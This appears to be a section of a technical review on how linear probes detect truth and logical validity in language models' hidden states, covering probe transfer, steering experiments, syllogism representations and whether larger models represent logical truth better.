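The validity and plausibility vectors might be similar because models represent many kinds of truth along related directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement:

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
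| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | "If P then Q" has the contrapositive "if not Q, then not P". | "If P then Q" has the contrapositive "if Q then P". |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
| Ethical | An action, correctly judged wrong or not wrong | The same action with the opposite judgement |

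Probes trained on any one kind separated true from false almost perfectly on new examples of that kind and transferred well to the other four. They largely failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user and when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data sets did well on every one, including those for these two cases.

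Ying and colleagues conclude that models' truth directions vary in how general they are. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on all the data sets, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on each data set, with its lowest score on logical statements. After they removed several such directions, new probes could still separate true from false within one data set, but most did little better than guessing on the others. Logical truth therefore seems to share some directions with factual truth and to have others of its own.

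This conclusion appears to conflict with *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which found that probes often fail to transfer between tasks and that their directions are nearly at right angles. Ying and colleagues respond that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes behave alike. It gives equal weight to every direction in the hidden states, although the states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

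$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Take two probes with weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine is $(1-9)/10=-0.8$, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But suppose the first entry of the hidden states has a standard deviation of 9, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is then

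$$\frac{81-9}{81+9}=0.8$$

The two probes mostly agree in practice, because the entry they disagree about hardly varies.

The Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly across pairs of data sets, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates true from false almost perfectly on that data, another probe with closely matching scores must do well too. Calculating the measure also requires a probe trained on the same kind of statement as the test data, so it can't predict transfer to a kind that nobody has labelled.

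The result still weakens the argument based on right angles, since a low ordinary cosine doesn't mean two probes behave differently. It also adds some uncertainty to Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures of 0.48 to 0.64, which are ordinary cosines.

The logical statements are a doubtful test of inference. Gemini 3 Pro generated them, and examples such as "99 < 100" and "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c" resemble textbook statements. A model could recognise the second as familiar, just as it recognises "Paris is the capital of France". Some false versions are also oddly worded, such as "If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c".

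Even if judging these statements takes inference, they can't show whether models separate validity from truth, because a correctly stated law of logic is also true. A better test would use statements about valid arguments with false conclusions. For example, "It follows from 'all canines are cats' and 'all canines are dogs' that some dogs are cats" is true, even though the argument's first premise and conclusion are false. If a probe trained only on facts scored such statements above similar ones about invalid arguments with true conclusions, that would be evidence of inference.

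### How a premise changes a statement's probed truth value

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether a truth probe judges a statement according to the premises in the prompt. One of their data sets uses school science questions. A prompt might state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that it is winter there in December, then ask when New York's days are shortest and give the answer "June". The other data set describes pictures that the model can't see, with pairs of sentences such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The prompts label each premise "correct" or "incorrect".

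They trained logistic-regression probes on LLaMA-2-7B using statements without premises, then tested them with premises added. These are the average probabilities that the probes gave to statements that the original premises support or contradict:

| Premise | Science, supported | Science, contradicted | Pictures, supported | Pictures, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
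| Labelled "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Without a premise, the average probability was 0.50 in both data sets. Adding a premise moved the probabilities in the right direction, even though the probes' training data contained no premises. In the science questions, labelling the premise "incorrect" weakened the effect, as it should.

In the picture data, the probe gave statements such as "The children are wet" about the same probability whether the premise about children in water was labeled correct or incorrect in the prompt. The model has no picture to check, so it can't be relying on its own knowledge of whether the premise is true. The probe is probably responding to the association between water and wetness rather than to the premise's meaning.

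Irrelevant premises caused a similar problem. In the science data, a premise of random characters changed the probability 1.04 times as much as a real premise on average, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much, ignoring the direction of the change. Training the probe on statements with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, so the probe's training explains only part of the problem.

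Schouten and colleagues also moved the hidden states of premises labelled "correct" towards "false" along a probe's direction in LLaMA-2-13B. The probability of statements the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of statements they contradicted rose. The probed truth value of a premise therefore has some effect on that of the conclusion. A model would need this dependence to reason from premises it represents as false.

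Longer contexts can have stronger effects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the probe's scores for answers about the model's experiences had reversed, while its scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The probe's direction seems to represent something closer to "true according to this conversation" than "true in the real world", at least for topics the conversation covers.

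### A shared sense of correctness or a confusion?

The similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors could mean that models have a general representation of "correct", which they apply to arguments in one task and to statements in the other. It could also mean that models confuse validity with plausibility.

The first interpretation could produce the observed similarity without any confusion. Suppose that $c$ is a shared component for "correct", while $a$ is specific to validity and $b$ to factual truth. If all three have the same length and are at right angles, then

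$$\cos(c+a,\;c+b)=\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2+|c|^2}=0.5$$

This is within the range that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. But the model need not confuse validity with truth, because validity alone could determine $c$ when the question is about an argument. This is more likely because they read the hidden states where the model is about to answer "valid" or "true". Poulis and colleagues similarly found that probes transferred better between equations and city facts when the prompt asked for a judgement. The control tasks don't rule out a shared component of this kind, because neither "harmless" nor "broader term" means "correct".

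The models' errors, however, are direct evidence that their immediate answers confuse validity with truth, and those errors may also affect the vectors. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, about 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid would have true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it labeled invalid. A vector that separates these two groups will pick up some information about whether the conclusion is true, even if the model represents validity separately.

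Grouping by the model's answers can't explain all of the similarity, because Qwen3-14B's two vectors remained similar even when it reasoned in writing and its answers hardly depended on whether the conclusion was true. A shared representation of correctness explains this better than confusion does. The most likely account combines the two interpretations: the models use a common representation for favourable verdicts, and when they answer immediately, the truth of the conclusion influences that verdict even though the question is only about validity. The regression gives some evidence that greater overlap strengthens this influence.

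Researchers could test this account by taking arguments that the model correctly calls valid and comparing those with true conclusions to those with false ones. If the model's states for true conclusions lay further along the validity vector, factual truth would be affecting its judgment of validity even where it didn't change the answer. Repeating the test at several layers would show whether this happens before the model reaches an answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues' steering worked only in late layers, so it provides little evidence about earlier stages.

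Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. They didn't test this, but results from SemEval 2026 Task 11, a research competition, show that further training can remove the bias from a system's answers. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the competition scored systems by dividing their accuracy by $1+\ln(1+\mathrm{CE})$, where CE measures the content effect. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a system on synthetic arguments with a penalty for content bias. The system was 100% accurate with no content effect on three of the four subtasks, including one that covered several languages. On the fourth, which added distracting premises to the multilingual arguments, its accuracy was 89% and its content effect was 2.89, for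 a score of 37.8.

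## Do models use the truth values that probes find?

A probe can read a truth value that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $t$ and $s$. Both are high for true statements because both come from the same memorised fact, but later layers use only $s$. A probe could read either entry equally well. To tell which one the model uses, a researcher has to change one entry and leave the other alone. Raising $s$ changes the model's answer from "false" to "true", while raising $t$ doesn't affect the answer.

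Entries like $t$ may be common, since Marks found that probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs that had no evident use. Patching can't separate $t$ from $s$ either, because it copies the whole state. Researchers therefore add a vector along the truth direction alone and check whether the answer changes.

### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a third, unlabelled statement followed by "This statement is:". They added a vector to the hidden states at the end of the third statement, where they had found information about its truth by patching. The vectors came from probes trained on other material, such as statements about cities or numbers, so the experiment tested whether they worked on a new topic.

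They scaled each vector $\theta$ so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turns the average false training statement into the average true one:

$$p(\mu^-+\theta)=p(\mu^+)$$

To measure the effect, they took the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" and averaged this difference over many statements. Let $PD^+$ be the average for true statements, $PD^-$ the average for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ the average for false ones after adding $\theta$. The normalised indirect effect is

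$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}$$

If $PD^-$ is −0.6, $PD^+$ is 0.8 and the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.5, the effect is $1.1/1.4\approx0.79$. A value of 0 means the intervention changed nothing. A value of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. For the reverse test, they subtracted $\theta$ from the states of true statements and swapped the two groups in the formula.

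| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
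| "Larger" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

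A mass-mean vector computed from statements about cities and their negations almost completely reversed the 13-billion-parameter model's judgements of Spanish translations. The model's answers therefore depend on something along the vector's direction that statements about cities share with statements about Spanish words.

Mass-mean vectors had larger effects than logistic-regression vectors in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false statements, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. We would expect this from the toy case of truth and fame, in which logistic regression found a good boundary but not the direction that stored truth.

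Part of the advantage may come from the scaling, however. The mass-mean vector is the whole difference between the two averages, $\mu^+-\mu^-$. A logistic-regression vector has to cover only the part of that difference that lies along its own direction. If the two directions meet at an angle $\varphi$, its length is

$$|\theta_{\mathrm{LR}}|=|\mu^+-\mu^-|\cos\varphi$$

so it is always the shorter of the two unless they point the same way. In the toy case, the lengths were 1.41 and 2. A comparison of vectors of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction.

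The choice of training statements had mixed effects. Adding negated cities made the mass-mean vector more effective in both models. Adding "smaller" comparisons to "larger" ones made it much less effective in the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the probe classified the Spanish statements more accurately. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. Perhaps true statements separate from false ones in nearly opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons in that model, so averaging the two cancels most of the difference and leaves a short vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions are the same, and adding "smaller" comparisons barely changed the effect. But cancellation could weaken the intervention only if the cancelled part also influenced answers about Spanish words, which would be odd for a feature such as "the first number is bigger".

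A vector that changes a model's answers may not represent truth. The probe trained on probable and improbable text is poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, yet its mass-mean vector had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. True Spanish translations are more probable than false ones, so a vector that made a statement seem more probable could produce the same answers as one that made it seem true. Repeating the interventions on negated translations, where true statements tend to be improbable, would help separate the two effects.

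### Can a general truth direction steer a model?

Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction steered in the wrong direction when the task was to recall a fact. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong one of the same type, $a^-$, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

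for each question $q$. They then added a truth direction, multiplied by −2, to the output of the feed-forward network at layer 15 and measured the change.

They compared one general direction, which separated true from false across all their training data, with 14 directions that each worked for a single data set. The specific directions raised the measure by an average of 0.05, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. If the measure uses natural logarithms, these changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93, so both effects are small.

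Steering had the largest effects on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. It did almost nothing where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions made wrong answers less probable and left the probability of correct ones unchanged. They reinforced knowledge that the model was already using.

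Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with features of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the measure even more. They also suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones. A probe could detect this sum even if the model used only the individual directions.

The general direction did have an effect, though, and it was slightly larger than the average for the specific directions. Reversing the sign of a small vector should roughly reverse its effect, so adding the general direction with the opposite sign might have helped a little. The experiment is better evidence that the general direction works poorly for improving recall than that the model doesn't use it.

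It doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's result either. They changed how a model represented a statement and asked the model whether that statement was true. Ying and colleagues added the same vector for every question, so it couldn't indicate which answer was correct.

Models may also have more than one truth direction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for a cone, which is the set of all vectors made by adding non-negative multiples of several basis vectors (a wedge, if there are two). Every direction in the cone should have the intended effect on the model's answers. They found cones with several dimensions in which interventions reliably reversed models' answers to factual statements while largely preserving unrelated behaviour. If models represent truth this way, two probes can find quite different directions that both affect the answer.

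### How a model holds the parts of an argument

To handle logic, a model needs to track more than truth values. It also has to track which category is the subject and which is the predicate, because "All gamblers are painters" doesn't mean the same as "All painters are gamblers". If a model only added a vector for "gamblers" to one for "painters", the two sentences would have the same representation.

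In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested one way a model could store this structure. They describe a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "subject". Every filler and every role has its own vector, and the tensor product $f\otimes r$ combines a filler's vector $f$ with its role's vector $r$ by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other.

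Let "gamblers" be $(1,2)$ and "painters" $(3,1)$, and let the subject role be $(1,0)$ and the predicate role $(0,1)$. "All gamblers are painters" then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the categories swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different matrices. Adding the word vectors alone would give $(4,3)$ for both. The structure is also easy to recover, since multiplying the matrix by the subject role gives $(1,2)$, the vector for "gamblers".

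McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to check whether a model's hidden states have this form. They choose the roles in advance, then fit the vectors $f_i$ and $r_i$, a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$h\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

comes as close as possible to the model's own states. They then replace those states with the output of the formula and let the model continue. If it still gives correct answers, the formula has preserved what the rest of the model needs.

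They applied this to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on six tasks, including syllogisms. A typical problem gave the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", then listed four conclusions and asked for the first that follows. Here the answer is "No gamblers are polite agents". The prompt made the model give its final answer without writing out any reasoning first.

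The roles that worked best for syllogisms combined a word's position in its sentence with the sentence's place in the problem, such as "adjective in the second premise". Each token's state held every word up to that token, and a word's role also depended on which token's state held it. McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each layer and replaced all the input states that varied between problems.

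GPT-OSS-20B was 76% accurate on the syllogisms with its own states, its lowest score on the six tasks. With the formula's states, average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. The number of parameters doesn't explain the good fit on syllogisms, because roles based only on word order did worse even though there were more of them (1,956 compared with 1,772).

The formula also limits where the deduction can take place. It adds up separate contributions from each word, so it has no term for a relation between words, such as whether the same category appears in both premises. The conclusion depends on such relations, so the model must be able to combine the premises after the replaced states, while it writes its answer. This suggests that the input states mainly store the parts of the argument, and that the model doesn't need them to contain a verdict on each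 conclusion.

The formula could fit well even if words and roles don't combine systematically, because it might have learned a separate vector for every pairing. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairings out of the fitting data, for example by never putting a certain noun in a certain position. On syllogisms with two of the omitted pairings, the model was 94% accurate with the formula's states. If the pairings had nothing in common, the best possible strategy would be to guess which word went where, and it would succeed half the time. The 94% comes from the examples used to tune the method and from a simpler set of syllogisms, so it isn't comparable with the 76%.

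### Editing one part of the input

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can edit one part of a representation without touching the rest. To replace the filler $f$ with $f'$ in the role $r$, McCoy and colleagues changed the model's own state to

$$h-W(f\otimes r)+W(f'\otimes r)$$

Each word affects the model's states at all later tokens, so they made the edit at every affected token and layer. In the arithmetic task, they replaced 3 with 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They could also change a word's role without changing the word. In a task where the model had to change a sentence's tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time.

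Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. That average includes arithmetic, code and grammar tasks, so it doesn't measure how well edits to syllogisms worked. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own token, changing its filler (the word's identity) still worked almost as well, but changing its role (the word's place in the structure) worked much less often. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread its role over later tokens.

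These edits are stronger evidence of use than a probe's score, because the model's answers followed changes to particular parts of its input. But they concern what the prompt contains, not whether its claims are true. The formula also doesn't explain how the model gets from the premises to the conclusion.

### A circuit for a small logic problem

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) traced such a process in Mistral-7B and in two Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains two rules ("A or B implies C" and "D implies E"), three facts (A is true, B is false and D is true), and a question about the truth value of C. The model has to begin its answer with the fact needed to answer the question, so its first word should be "A", or "D" if the question is about E.

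They copied the activity of individual attention heads between prompts that differed in the question and checked which heads changed the first word. The heads that mattered fell into four groups, which work roughly in this order:

1. Heads at the token for C find the rule that has C as its conclusion.
2. Other heads carry information about that rule to the end of the prompt.
3. From there, a third group attends to the facts about the rule's premises, A and B.
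4. The last group selects the fact that settles the question and makes "A" the most probable first word.

So the model picks the relevant rule before it looks up the facts, and it doesn't need to work out everything that follows from the prompt. The interventions show that these heads affect the answer. But the prompt states which claims are true, so the heads could be responding to the words "true" and "false" near each letter. The circuit therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same truth direction that probes find in statements about cities.

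### Is there knowledge that the answers don't show?

If a model did not use some of the truth values it represented, a probe could be right where the model is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) reported something like this in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. A linear classifier they trained on the hidden states at the tokens containing the exact answer detected errors better than existing methods. It generalised only to tasks that needed similar skills, which they took as evidence against a universal truth feature.

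Whether this counts as hidden knowledge depends on whether the probe is compared with the word the model writes or with the probabilities it assigns to all possible words. For example, a model might answer "YES" whenever its score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" is above zero. If this margin is 6 and 5 for two valid arguments and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones, the model answers "YES" to all four and is right half the time. But the valid arguments have the higher margins, so a threshold of 4.5 would make every answer correct. A perfectly accurate probe would then add nothing to what the output probabilities already contain.

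Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real case close to this one. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, but probes trained on other argument structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

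| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the margin between "YES" and "NO" | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when choosing between "YES" and "NO" | 50.0% | 94.3% |

The smaller model's output already contained most of the apparently hidden information, but its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations too far towards "YES". Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other argument structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt brought the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to 82%, while largely preserving how the margin ranked the arguments.

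One weakness of this test is that 527 of the 600 altered conclusions reversed the polarity of the valid ones, so some may have looked odd regardless of the premises. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones. Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the conclusion alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. The prompt lists an ant's moves on a grid, and the model has to judge a claim about where the ant ends up. On short paths the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the hidden states contained information that the output lacked. On longer paths the scores were only 0.58 and 0.54, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer.

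Other comparisons from late 2026 also found small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC for detecting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the baseline was nearly perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had a baseline that used only features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise.

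The second of these studies offers a reason for such small gains. A model's hidden states must contain its decision to refuse a question, because the model makes that decision itself, but they need not represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. When a model gives a wrong answer through a misleading association with the subject, its hidden states look much like those for a correct answer, which makes the error hard for a probe to detect.

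Correctness directions, which work like mass-mean probes, have produced much larger gains. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed one from only 50 labelled questions by averaging the difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers. They then chose the answer that lay furthest along it. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this beat choosing the most probable answer by up to 32 percentage points on school science and general exam questions. On TruthfulQA, the gain was 38 to 52 points.

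Choosing the most probable answer is a weak baseline, however, because the probability of a text also depends on its length and wording. Using the direction to judge single answers, rather than to choose between several, gave an AUROC of only 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer.

On TruthfulQA, the most probable answer is often a popular misconception. A probe can learn from labelled examples that the benchmark counts the less popular answer as correct, but a baseline without labels cannot. In two of the models that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the direction for TruthfulQA was also nearly perpendicular to the directions for the other benchmarks. A probe's success on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect what it learned from the labels as much as knowledge missing from the model's answers.

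A high probe score alone is thus weak evidence of hidden knowledge, meaning information in the entry $t$ that is missing from the entry $s$. The probe also has to beat the model's own probabilities, with a fair threshold and the same labelled examples for both. If the two tie, the model may still use the truth value, because output that ranks statements as well as the probe does is what one would expect if the information had reached the answer through use.

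## Do larger models represent logical truth better?

Probes usually work better on larger models, and are more likely to work on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. The evidence is strongest for simple facts and negations. Results conflict for statements that take several steps to judge. Few studies compare models of different sizes that were trained the same way.

In one of the broadest comparisons, *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that ranged from facts about cities to tracking coin flips. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares models of different sizes within two families by how strongly their hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers. The table lists these comparisons and those from studies of truth, negation and validity.

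| Study | Models | Statements | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B, 70B | Facts, negations, numbers, "and", "or" | Accuracy on other data sets | Higher at 13B and 70B than at 7B |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B, 70B | "Larger" and "smaller" | Directions of greatest variation | Surface words at 7B, opposite directions at 13B, one shared direction at 70B |
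| Bao and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, 13B; Llama-3.1 8B, 70B | Negations | Topics out of six with AUROC above 0.5 | 0, 4, 4 and 5 (6 for the 70B Instruct version) |
| Bao and colleagues | The same | "And", "or" | Transfer from single facts and negations | Better in more capable models |
| Poulis and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, 9B; Llama-3.2 3B; Llama-3.1 8B | Counting, arithmetic | Transfer | Breaks down at the same level of difficulty in all four |
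| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3B, 8B, 70B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B | Five kinds of truth | Transfer | Similar pattern at 8B and 70B |
| Jin and colleagues | Gemma 2B, 7B; LLaMA-2 7B, 13B; Qwen 0.5B to 14B | City facts, coin flips | Accuracy | Facts near the ceiling; coin flips better with size in Gemma, worse in LLaMA-2 |
| *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* | Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B; Llama-3.2 1B, 3B | Mixed facts | AUROC | 0.762 to 0.882; 0.831 to 0.903 |
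| *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* | Llama 1B, 8B; Qwen 1.5B, 7B | Answers to questions | Signal relative to noise | 8.1 to 11.2; 8.4 to 14.9 |
| Villuri and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, 8B | Arguments | AUROC | 0.964 to 0.989 |

### Number comparisons at three sizes

In LLaMA-2, probes transferred better at 13 and 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. At the two larger sizes, probes trained on number comparisons transferred well to Spanish translations with every probing method Marks and Tegmark tried. At 7 billion, mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression and CCS, but this gap disappeared in the larger models.

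They also plotted the directions along which the states for number comparisons vary most. At 7 billion parameters, statements clustered by their words, so that those containing "eighty" appeared together. At 13 billion, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". At 70 billion, they separated in the same direction for both words.

The change between 13 and 70 billion need not mean that the larger model has gained a new feature. The two-direction account of negation can be applied here too, with "the first number is bigger" in place of the underlying fact. If truth has strength $\alpha$ in the hidden state, this other feature has strength $\beta$, and the two are at right angles, then the cosine between the truth directions for "larger" and "smaller" is

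$$\frac{\alpha^2-\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$$

This is −0.8 with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, so the directions are nearly opposite, and 0.8 with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$. Both models could represent both features, with truth the weaker one at 13 billion parameters and the stronger one at 70 billion. Marks and Tegmark give a similar explanation, and suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties more prominently.

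The plot for the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show that the model lacks a truth feature either, because the plots include only the directions with the most variation. Marks's later test with "Alice" and "Bob" showed that probes can detect much weaker features.

Larger models did not give better results on every test. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities did worse on negated ones in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model also doesn't always represent a summary of the sentence at the full stop, so a probe that reads the full stop may underestimate how well the model represents truth.

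Steering improved more clearly. For logistic-regression vectors, the normalised indirect effect, averaged over the four sets of true and false training statements and both directions of change, rose from 0.24 at 13 billion parameters to 0.79 at 70 billion. For mass-mean vectors, it rose from 0.72 to 0.83. The logistic-regression vector gets shorter as the angle between it and the mass-mean vector grows, so a smaller angle in the larger model could explain much of its gain. The angle would shrink if truth overlapped less with other features, which is easier in a wider hidden state. The larger model's hidden state has 8,192 entries, compared with 5,120 in the smaller model.

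### Transfer to negation

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. The negations require no additional facts, so if a model encodes the affirmative facts, a failure on the negations must come from how it represents "not" or from the probe.

Their threshold for success, an AUROC of 0.5, is low. A direction unrelated to truth would exceed it about half the time, and so would succeed on three of the six topics on average. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by tossing a coin for each topic:

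| Model | Successful topics | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 | 1.6% |

These probabilities are rough because the topics aren't independent, but four successes are clearly weak evidence. Llama-2-7B's zero successes are as unlikely by chance as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's six. The zero suggests the probes classified the negated statements backwards, which would happen if the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ were longer than the general direction $t_G$. The smallest model may therefore represent the underlying fact clearly but the truth of the negated statement only weakly.

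Size can't be the main reason for the differences among the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the older Llama-2-13B, and Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Llama-2-7B, also succeeded on four topics. Bao and colleagues therefore relate transfer to a model's general capability rather than its number of parameters. Capability depends on training data and methods as well as size.

A model could also fail this test because the chosen layer comes too early. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, but in the Instruct version, transfer improves after that layer. They had little evidence for choosing a layer in Llama-2-7B, because only Spanish translations showed a clear peak at any layer.

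Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer between affirmative, negated and "and" statements about cities in all four of their models. The smallest, Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, is less than a third of the size of Llama-2-7B. Consistent truth directions for simple statements evidently don't require a large model, at least on this topic. In principle, even a very small model can be enough, since Ravfogel and colleagues produced a truth direction in a model with one layer.

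### Do complex statements gain more?

The coin-flip task used by Jin and colleagues is a useful test because it requires no knowledge of the world. A coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. It is if the number of flips is even, so the task is an XOR with more than two inputs.

Their examples have four people, so there are 16 combinations of flips. If a hidden state held only a separate value for each person, a linear probe could classify at most 11 of the 16 (69%) correctly. It could reach 11 by answering "heads" whenever at least two people flip the coin. If all combinations are equally common, a higher score is evidence that the model has combined the flips.

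| Model | City facts, middle layers | Coin flips, middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 93.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 97.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 98.3% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 99.7% | 91.5% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 99.3% | 82.5% |

Gemma 2B scores about what a probe could reach by adding up separate flips, while Gemma 7B scores far above that. This is some of the best evidence that a larger model combines truth values better. But the larger LLaMA-2 model scores 9 points lower than the smaller one. Jin and colleagues tested on 100 of their 500 coin-flip problems, so this drop has a standard error of almost 5 points and could be partly noise. The prompt also ends by asking for the answer, so the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

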